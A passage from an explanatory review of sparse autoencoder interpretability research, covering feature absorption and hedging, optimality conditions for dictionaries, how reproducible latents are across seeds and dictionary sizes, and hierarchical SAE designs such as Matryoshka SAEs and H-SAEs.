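$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This eigenvector is proportional to $a + 0.11\,b$ and lowers the mean error to 0.089. It adds a small error on the common inputs, but this lowers the mean squared error overall because the improvement on the rare inputs is larger. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way.

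If the child occurs in a fifth of parent inputs, the same calculation gives $a + 0.24\,b$. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with one latent on data with this frequency, and the child's share in the SAE's latent was about a quarter of the parent's.

Hedging does not require a hierarchy. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative component of the other. When they tended to occur together without a strict hierarchy, the latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one.

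| For a parent and its child | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only the parent |
| Change in the parent's encoder | Subtracts the child | Adds some of the child |
| Change in the parent's decoder | None | Adds some of the child |
| Gets worse with | A larger dictionary | A smaller dictionary |

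Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used decoder directions to detect hedging in an SAE trained on a language model. They added 64 latents to the trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Absorption does not change the parent's decoder direction, so they attributed the remaining movement to hedging.

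In tests on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents all showed hedging, and it was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. In a separate test, a single latent added to an SAE came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented an HTML attribute used for these and other kinds of links, which is what hedging between a parent and child feature would produce.

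No dictionary size avoids both hedging and absorption. Because Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries inside a large one, they reduce absorption but increase hedging.

Changing L0 does not remove the conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE can mix features even when it has a latent for each one. They generated data from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents per input (an L0 of 5). Its latents mixed the features, but its reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the true features at the same L0. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features, but SAEs with an L0 of 18 mixed some of them again.

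Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Shi and colleagues point out that a latent that mixes correlated features can still describe the network correctly, because the network itself may merge those features.

### Which features can coexist in an optimal dictionary?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both errors from the loss for dictionaries trained with squared error and an L1 penalty. At a local minimum, no small change to the dictionary or the activations lowers this loss. This restricts which latents can coexist.

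For two latents, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their activations and $\theta$ the angle between their decoder directions. Rescale the second latent's activations by subtracting their mean $\bar z_2$ and dividing by it, so that a silent latent has the value $-1$:

$$\tilde z_2 = \frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

At a local minimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values that $\tilde z_2$ takes when the first latent is inactive. The same condition must hold with the two latents swapped. In a larger dictionary, the corresponding condition applies to all the cosines jointly, and the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the data points.

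The dictionary $\{a, b\}$ fails this test. Whenever the parent is absent, the child is also absent, so $\tilde z_2 = -1$ in all those cases and the condition requires $\cos\theta = 1$. A parent and child can therefore have separate latents of this kind only if both latents point in the same direction.

The absorbing dictionary passes because its cosine is 0.71 and the range includes $-0.71$. When the parent latent is inactive, the child latent can be inactive (on words that don't start with S) or active (on "short"), so the range runs from $-1$ to a positive number. Swapping the latents gives the same result.

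Latents easily pass the test if silencing one still lets the others vary over their full range, as with independent features. Mutually exclusive categories can also pass. Splitting turns a hierarchy into exclusive categories by giving each child its own latent. Absorption does the same but with one leftover category, such as words starting with S that have no latent of their own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting.

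A second condition is that some features have no latent. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for Labradors, the "dog" latent has to include some of the Labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found this mixing in small SAEs.

The theory also predicts that splitting can continue well beyond any natural set of features. As with the colored shapes, replacing two active latents with one that points directly at the input lowers the L1 penalty, so with an unlimited dictionary, one optimal solution has a latent for every data point. This counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would find the true features, at least for SAEs with this loss.

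Dorrell checked the first condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, no pair violated it on text like the SAE's training data. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code, and most involved hierarchies. For instance, a latent for French loanwords, which rarely fires on English text, fired on French text every time a certain grammatical latent did.

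The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them and still not be optimal. The theory also assumes each input gets the activations that minimize the loss, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder. It does not cover the effects of other designs, such as TopK.

The parent does not always lose. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a nearly opposite outcome, in which several children collapse into one parent direction. In their model, each active child adds one unit of the parent direction and $\alpha$ units of a direction of its own. With $k$ children active, separate child latents cost $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty and leave no error. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is therefore cheaper when

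$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

When only one child is active at a time, there is no such threshold, and the dictionary of child latents is always better. The formula compares only these two dictionaries and assumes that the children's own directions are perpendicular. In simulations with trained TopK SAEs, the change happened near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside child latents.

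### Do trained SAEs reach these solutions?

A solution with a low loss matters in practice only if training can find it. Plascencia tested whether it can on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, so the features were in superposition. The experiment was meant to produce a phase diagram showing the settings under which SAEs recover the true features or merge them.

The features came in 128 pairs. In nested pairs, the second feature could occur only with the first. Each of the other features occurred in one input out of 32, so with no nested pairs, about eight features were active at once. Plascencia varied the fraction of nested pairs, the L1 penalty and the dictionary size, which was 128, 256 or 512.

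An SAE counted as recovering the true features only if it had a separate latent for each one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to that feature. It counted as merging features only if it had a latent close to a mixture of two of them. Plascencia first trained 200 SAEs with ten of the 165 combinations of settings, using all the data for each update. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more across all 165 combinations, using the usual small batches.

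None of the 3,500 SAEs recovered the true features, and none contained a merge. The first 200 reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but most of their latents pointed in directions unlike any true feature. The typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity with it of between about 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. The share of latents active on each input was also 10 to 28 times the share of true features active. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Training for twice as long at one setting made almost no difference.

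This experiment is weak evidence about hierarchy, because the SAEs failed even when no pairs were nested. Nesting also made the child features 32 times rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity. All the SAEs used the basic L1 design and the same random set of feature directions, and the smallest dictionaries had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features.

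The results show that a mathematical optimum can poorly predict what an SAE learns. The MAIS proof predicts a merged direction for two nested features when the activations can take their optimal values. Plascencia's SAEs had 256 features, were trained on a finite dataset, and used an encoder that had to compute the activations in one step. The experiment does not establish which of these differences, or what aspect of training, prevented the merge.

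## Do dictionaries of different sizes share a fixed set of features?

If a network has a fixed set of features, SAEs of different sizes should find overlapping parts of it. Researchers can test this by counting the latents that the SAEs have in common. They also need a baseline, because two SAEs of the same size can end up with different latents just because they started training from different random values.

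### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters. To compare two SAEs, they matched the latents one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

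Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained with different random seeds on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared only 30%. Adding more seeds produced matches for more latents, but the gains were slow. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

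Many of the unshared latents still had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description accurately predicted when it fired. The latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

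The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents in small GPT-2 SAEs of equal size. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they get larger, and that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses.

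### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues argue that a network could have a fixed set of features, which they call atoms, even though SAEs differ in this way. Their theory starts from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$. The $M$ columns of $A$ are unit vectors, each giving the direction of one atom, and $z(x)$ gives the strength of each atom. The strengths are nonnegative, and at most $K$ are positive for any input. $M$ can be much larger than the number of dimensions.

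The postulate also requires the directions to be well separated. For every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If two different sets of strengths gave the same activations, their difference $v$ would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $Av$ would be zero, which the condition forbids. The activations therefore determine the strengths.

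Peng and colleagues use this postulate to prove that the atoms are unique in a certain sense. Suppose another well-separated dictionary has $m$ directions, uses at most $k$ of them per input, and also reproduces every activation exactly. Then $k$ must be at least $K$. If $k = K$ and $m = M$, the dictionary contains the same atoms in a different order. If it has fewer directions than there are atoms, $k$ must be at least $2K$, so some inputs need at least twice as many directions as atoms.

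The theorem assumes that the strengths are "rich", meaning that for every set of $K$ atoms, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the combinations of strengths that occur. The earlier example of colored shapes breaks this assumption because every blue square had "blue" and "square" at strength 1, so one latent for their sum could replace two. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane. One latent covers only a line, and no finite number of lines can cover part of a plane, so a dictionary of combinations would no longer be exact. Whether large SAEs should learn combinations therefore depends partly on how much the strengths vary in a real network, which the theorem does not address.

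### The recovery principle

A real SAE usually has fewer latents than there are atoms, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. The recovery principle describes what such an SAE should learn. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, meaning the share of inputs on which it is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. The tail mass is the total prevalence of the atoms beyond the first $m$:

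$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The theorem covers any dictionary of $m$ latents that uses at most $K$ per input and whose squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Such a dictionary recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs. A larger dictionary has a smaller tail mass, so more atoms pass the test, and those that already passed still pass. The theorem also requires that the strengths vary smoothly and that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other.

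Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A very small vocabulary might have one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, the person would then need another word that cancels the sidewalk. Using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" instead would take no more effort.

The proof first shows that if a dictionary accurately reconstructs the inputs that use some set of $K$ atoms, then $K$ of its latents span almost the same subspace as those atoms. To match a single atom such as "tree" to a latent, the proof then compares all the accurately reconstructed sets that include it. These sets have only "tree" in common, so the corresponding sets of latents share only one latent, which must point along "tree".

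The guarantee is weak. If the prevalence of the $i$-th atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles the guaranteed number of atoms but halves their share of the latents. The guarantee also depends on a constant $C$, which is above $10^{77}$ in the published proof when $K = 32$, the lowest limit on active latents in the experiments below. The condition therefore holds only if the atoms in the tail almost never occur. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is not tight, and the SAEs they trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem gives a reason to expect common features to persist, but it does not predict how many will.

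### Parents and children

Hierarchies need a separate theorem because a child feature never occurs without its parent. The theorem assumes that atoms come in families of one parent and two children, and that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. An SAE recovers a family if the parent's prevalence exceeds the total prevalence of all but the $m/3$ most common families by a constant factor. Here, recovery means only that three latents fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and its two children, respectively.

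The directions of the latents are not unique. Suppose the parent has direction $a$ and strength $s$, and the child has direction $b$ and strength $t$. For any number $\lambda$,

$$s\,a + t\,b = (s + \lambda t)\,a + t\,(b - \lambda a)$$

If $\lambda$ is zero or positive, the latents on the right fire on exactly the same inputs as the parent and child. A comma latent could therefore point along the network's comma direction or along the difference between "comma" and "punctuation", and it would fire on the same inputs either way.

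With a negative $\lambda$, the same identity describes absorption. Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives the parent a strength of $s - t$, which is zero when parent and child are equally strong. The theorem's assumption that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent rules this out, because $s - t$ would be negative on those inputs and SAE activations cannot be negative.

The theorem's setup also removes the incentive for absorption in the earlier examples. It allows up to $K$ active latents without penalty, so using fewer doesn't reduce the SAE's loss. Absorption can still reduce the loss of an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty or with a limit below $K$.

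### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. The researchers embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages with each model, then trained TopK SAEs on the vectors, with nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. The limit on active latents, $k$, was 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for larger ones up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest.

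The researchers counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE. They matched decoder directions one-to-one between each pair of SAEs, requiring a similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents persisted for the Google model and 69.4% for NVIDIA's. When the researchers instead compared the latents' activations on the same texts, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

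They also trained second copies of three of the Google SAEs with new random seeds, which gives a baseline for the effect of size:

| Dictionary size | Latents matched in a second SAE of the same size | Latents matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

At 32,768 latents, almost as many latents go unmatched when the seed changes as when the size changes. The size test is easier there, however, because only two larger SAEs remain to compare. As the dictionary grows, the percentage of latents that match across seeds falls, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number that match rises steeply.

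The theory predicts that common atoms will persist, and common latents tended to. For dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, Peng and colleagues found that a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The link between prevalence and persistence was weaker in the smallest SAEs. Larger SAEs also kept a similar number of very common latents and added rarer ones, so they do not simply divide everything more finely. By contrast, when the researchers sorted the same vectors into more clusters, all the clusters became smaller.

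If there is a fixed set of atoms, SAEs trained on different data should also learn them. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of their datasets, such as the datasets built from Wikipedia and the datasets that were not. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of mixtures. For principal components fitted to the same mixtures, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. Eight of the ten pairs of mixtures had at least one dataset in common, which makes matches more likely, but that is also true for the principal components.

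The comparison with PCA tells us less about coarse descriptions than about individual features. When several eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the components within the space they span, so two sets of components can have few matching directions and still span almost the same subspace. The result shows that single SAE directions are more reproducible than single principal components, but it doesn't include a comparison of the subspaces that the top components span.

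The two embedding models also shared some latents. About 11,000 latents in the largest SAEs, or 8%, had a counterpart in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Their subjects included trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code.

### Why general latents disappear and return

The theorem for hierarchies predicts that a large enough SAE will have latents for both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this with three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they used half the data to choose the latent and activation threshold that best identified it, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

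For some parents the score fell before it rose. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" in the Google SAEs fired on words with four different beginnings:

| Dictionary size | Active latents ($k$) | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents covered most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and no latent covered words beginning with "a" in general. The largest SAE had both latents for the two-letter beginnings and a general latent for "a".

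Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a "molecular" model, in which a molecule is a latent that mixes several atoms. Suppose every text about a cat has the activation vector "pet" plus "cat", every text about a dog has "pet" plus "dog", and the three directions are perpendicular and of length one. What the SAE learns depends on how many latents it can devote to this family:

- With one latent, the best direction is two parts "pet" to one part each of "cat" and "dog". It fires on all the texts but leaves a squared error of 0.5.
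- With two latents, the SAE can learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". It reconstructs every text exactly with one active latent, but nothing fires on pets in general.
- With three latents, it can learn the atoms themselves and use two of them for each text.

In this simple version the third latent doesn't help, because two already give an exact reconstruction. It becomes useful when the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, since "pet plus cat" contains them in a fixed ratio. Even then, the SAE must be able to activate two latents at once for this family. If $k$ is too low for that, combined latents such as "pet plus cat" remain the better choice, however large the dictionary is.

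The experiments support this role for $k$. When Peng and colleagues trained the smaller SAEs with $k = 128$, as in the largest ones, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of feature splitting. Because $k$ and dictionary size increased together in the main experiment, the return of the general latent is not evidence that a larger dictionary alone would restore it. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, absorption also fell as SAEs used more latents per input, but it rose with dictionary size.

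Raising $k$ brought back general latents, but it usually made latents as a whole less likely to persist. The researchers replaced SAEs of three sizes for each model with versions that had $k = 128$ and measured persistence again. It fell in five of the six cases, including a drop from 72.6% to 58.7% for the Google SAE with 4,096 latents.

### Does a persistent latent have to be an atom?

A match at 0.7 cannot show that a latent is atomic, because a molecule such as "pet plus cat" is similar enough to each of its parts to match either one, like "blue square" in the earlier example. Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter rule for the SAEs trained on different data, counting a pair only if neither latent had another possible partner. The match rate hardly changed, at 25% to 57%. Few latents therefore had several possible partners, but a molecule with only one would still pass.

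The molecular model also reverses the approach of the meta-SAEs, which broke the latents of a large SAE into more general parts. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms and break down the latents of smaller SAEs. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 fired on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on questions about the Transformers franchise. A combination of 17 directions from the largest SAE reproduced its direction with a similarity of 0.975, and several of those directions came from latents that each represented just one of these subjects. The example persuasively explains why a small SAE mixes meanings. But in both methods the researchers decide in advance which dictionary supplies the parts, so neither decomposition shows which parts the network uses.

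About 30% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs did not persist, nor did more than half of those in the 32,768-latent SAEs. Under the theory, some latents should be lost because rare atoms do not meet the recovery condition. In simulations with true atoms and the correct $k$, however, 92% to 99% of latents persisted by activation, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. Persistence was much lower in the embedding models than in this ideal case, either because their activations do not fit the postulate or because the SAEs had the wrong $k$ or too little training.

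### Stability inside language models

Most interpretability research examines the inner layers of models that generate text, not embedding models. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test of their theory. No one has yet repeated their experiments across dictionary sizes there, but a large study of random seeds gives some relevant evidence.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% of the latents in at most 5%.

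The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable latents were mostly about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable latents were more often about phrases and broader groups of meaning. This fits the theory's claim that SAEs agree on common features first.

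The instability persisted with more training, leveling off at about 8% of latents after 10 billion tokens. It increased with $k$, from 5% at $k = 32$ to 12% at $k = 80$. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one SAE, taken together, spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another, a pattern that a theory of individual atoms can miss. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided up the plane differently. PCA has the same ambiguity when eigenvalues are equal. For features like these 20, the subspace may be a better unit of description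 than any single latent. Twenty directions in one plane also violate the separation condition in the atomic theory's postulate, so the theory's guarantees would not apply to them.

As a check, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters. Almost no latents were stable, although their automated descriptions could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something the language model learned, and measuring it can reveal meaningless latents that description scores do not.

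The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the strict test that both encoder and decoder must match. A type of TopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its latents. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a reproducible set of latents.

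Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such SAEs converge on the same latents as data increases if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. SAEs trained from different seeds can therefore disagree because many dictionaries are equally good, which would count against the existence of atoms, or because training stops at different imperfect solutions.

### More consistent latents through sparse coding

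Changing the training method can show how much of the disagreement comes from imperfect solutions. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) replaces the one-step encoder of an ordinary SAE with sparse coding, which searches for the best activations separately for each input. Its method, ConSDL, alternates between finding activations for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary. It then corrects the activations for the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty and discourages nearly identical directions among latents that fire together.

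On artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 true features, ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs did well in the easier settings but failed in the harder ones. For example, with about 9,000 equally common features, the directions in a TopK SAE had an average similarity of only 0.23 with the true ones. A correct set of features existed in every setting, so disagreement between ordinary SAEs does not prove that a network has no fixed features.

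Choi and colleagues then compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two language models and two image models, training each version with three seeds. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.84 for ConSDL, 17.6% higher than the average for the six SAEs. The correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.78, 35.9% higher than the SAE average. ConSDL's improvement over the best SAE design on each measure was smaller, at 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for activations. Better optimization therefore made the latents' activations more reproducible, but an existing design already achieved most of the gain in directions. All four models were small, and ConSDL takes more compute to train.

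Latents that are reproducible across seeds can still change with dictionary size. In an image model, a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 latents had one latent for golden retrievers. In a dictionary of 12,288, six latents resembled it, and they responded to details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Ordinary SAEs kept an almost identical retriever latent at both sizes. Across all four models, reproducible ConSDL latents were more likely than reproducible latents from L1 and TopK SAEs to have several counterparts in the larger dictionary. The larger ConSDL dictionary also used about four times as many latents per input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. It still shows that a latent can be reproducible at one size without being indivisible.

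### What the two sides disagree about

Paulo and Belrose's measurements are broadly compatible with those of Peng and colleagues. In both studies, a larger dictionary shares a smaller percentage of its latents across seeds, and common latents are more likely to be shared than rare ones. Paulo and Belrose emphasize the falling percentage and require both the encoder and decoder to match, while Peng and colleagues emphasize the rising number of matches and usually compare only decoder directions.

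They disagree about the latents that do not match. Paulo and Belrose take these as evidence that the activations can be divided up in many ways, with no universal set of features behind them. Peng and colleagues think they are mixtures that would separate into atoms in a larger SAE with the right $k$. The existing evidence favors a shared core of common features, at least in the models tested, but it does not show that the remaining latents would also converge.

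The atomic theory is hard to refute on this point because its guarantee allows the persistent share of a dictionary to shrink towards zero as the dictionary grows. A persistence rate of 70% supports the theory, but it would also have been consistent with a rate of 20%. Peng and colleagues hope that others will prove a stronger version of the recovery principle. If that version specified how many latents should persist at a given size and $k$, experiments like theirs could also provide evidence against the theory.

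## Can a sparse autoencoder be built to learn a hierarchy?

An ordinary SAE has a flat dictionary, in which no latent ranks above another, and its loss is often lower when general latents are missing or have gaps. Since 2025, researchers have designed several SAEs that build a hierarchy into the loss, the encoder or the dictionary. Some of these designs greatly reduce absorption, but it is less clear whether the hierarchies they produce exist in the network or come from the design.

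### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues named the Matryoshka SAE after Russian nesting dolls because it contains smaller SAEs. Its latents have a fixed order, and the first $m$ of them, called a prefix, have to reconstruct the input without the rest. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Training minimizes the sum of the errors for all the prefix sizes in the set $\mathcal{M}$, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing:

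$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 to only one, so training favors putting the most broadly useful directions first.

The earlier example of "short", with activations $a + b$, shows why nesting discourages absorption. Suppose a prefix contains the parent latent, with direction $a$, but not the child. If the parent latent fires on "short", the prefix misses only $b$, for a squared error of 1. If the child has absorbed this case, the parent latent does not fire and the prefix misses both directions, for an error of 2. This extra error can outweigh the full dictionary's gain from using one fewer latent.

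Nesting is less effective against partial absorption. If the parent latent fires on "short" at $1 - \delta$ instead of 1, the prefix error is $1 + \delta^2$, which barely changes when $\delta$ is small. An L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ on the full dictionary falls by about $\lambda\delta$, so the total loss is lowest near $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the parent latent still fires on "short", but at about 0.91 instead of 1.

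Bussmann and colleagues compared their Gemma SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each token. With an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs also isolated single concepts better, and their latents overlapped less. In a separate comparison at 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions and 55% in the BatchTopK ones. On most tests, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

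Reconstruction is worse because every general latent that stays active takes one of the 40 places that a BatchTopK SAE could use for something else. At higher L0, Gemma's predictions were about as good with either design's reconstructed activations, so the missing variance may have little effect on the model's predictions. Training took about 50% longer.

The balance between hierarchy and reconstruction also depends on how the designer weights the prefixes. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, Gemma's predictions improved to match BatchTopK in a shorter training run, but absorption got worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect.

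Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption are artifacts of the training objective, not fundamental limits of SAEs. Two results weaken this conclusion. The small prefixes are prone to hedging, as described earlier. And in tests on models trained only on board games, where researchers know which features to expect, Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features no better than other designs, and somewhat worse at high L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also points out that nesting doesn't ensure that separate training runs find the same latents.

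*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) applies the same idea to sparsity. CLIP is an OpenAI model that represents images and captions in one vector space. The paper's SAE must reconstruct each input from its few strongest activations, then from progressively larger sets. The strongest latents can differ between inputs, so the design does not reserve any latents for general features.

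### A small dictionary for every parent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) that, unlike Matryoshka SAEs, records which latents are the children of which parent. Each parent latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when the parent is active.

The design follows earlier work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. They found that a model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and that the distinguishing directions for one category lie in a subspace with few dimensions. The H-SAE's reconstruction has the same form:

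$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, \text{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

$K$ is the set of active parents, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and direction of parent $j$. The matrix $V_j$ maps the input into the parent's subspace, which has four or eight dimensions. $\text{SAE}_j$ then activates one of 16 or 64 children, and $U_j$ maps the result back. The loss adds a tenth of the parents' reconstruction error to that of the whole SAE, so that the parents are useful by themselves. It also includes small penalties on the activations and on overlap between parents.

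In an H-SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one parent latent responded to marriage and had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. A second parent responded to airports, with one child for US airports and another for airport size.

The H-SAE absorbed less than an ordinary TopK SAE on the first-letter test. It also had fewer duplicate latents for different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. For English and French, an average of 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. The H-SAE did better on all six pairs of languages.

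The H-SAE's reconstructions were also better, and it matched an ordinary SAE that needed four times as much computation. But the H-SAE could use 64 directions per token, compared with the ordinary SAE's 32, because each of its 32 active parents also activated a child. The result is good evidence that the design saves computation, which it does by leaving most of the small dictionaries idle on any input, but weaker evidence that a hierarchy describes the activations more efficiently.

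The H-SAE also makes strong assumptions about the hierarchy. It has exactly two levels, every parent has the same number of children, and a parent can activate only one child at a time. A parent latent for cities could not activate both "capital" and "port" for Lisbon.

### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in one step. Their matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) chooses latents one at a time, and after each choice it subtracts what that latent explains. Starting from $r_0 = x - b$, step $t$ is

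$$i_t = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = r_{t-1} - (d_{i_t} \cdot r_{t-1})\, d_{i_t}$$

The vector $r_t$ is the residual, the part of the input that the chosen latents have not yet explained. It is always perpendicular to the direction chosen last, and Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones too.

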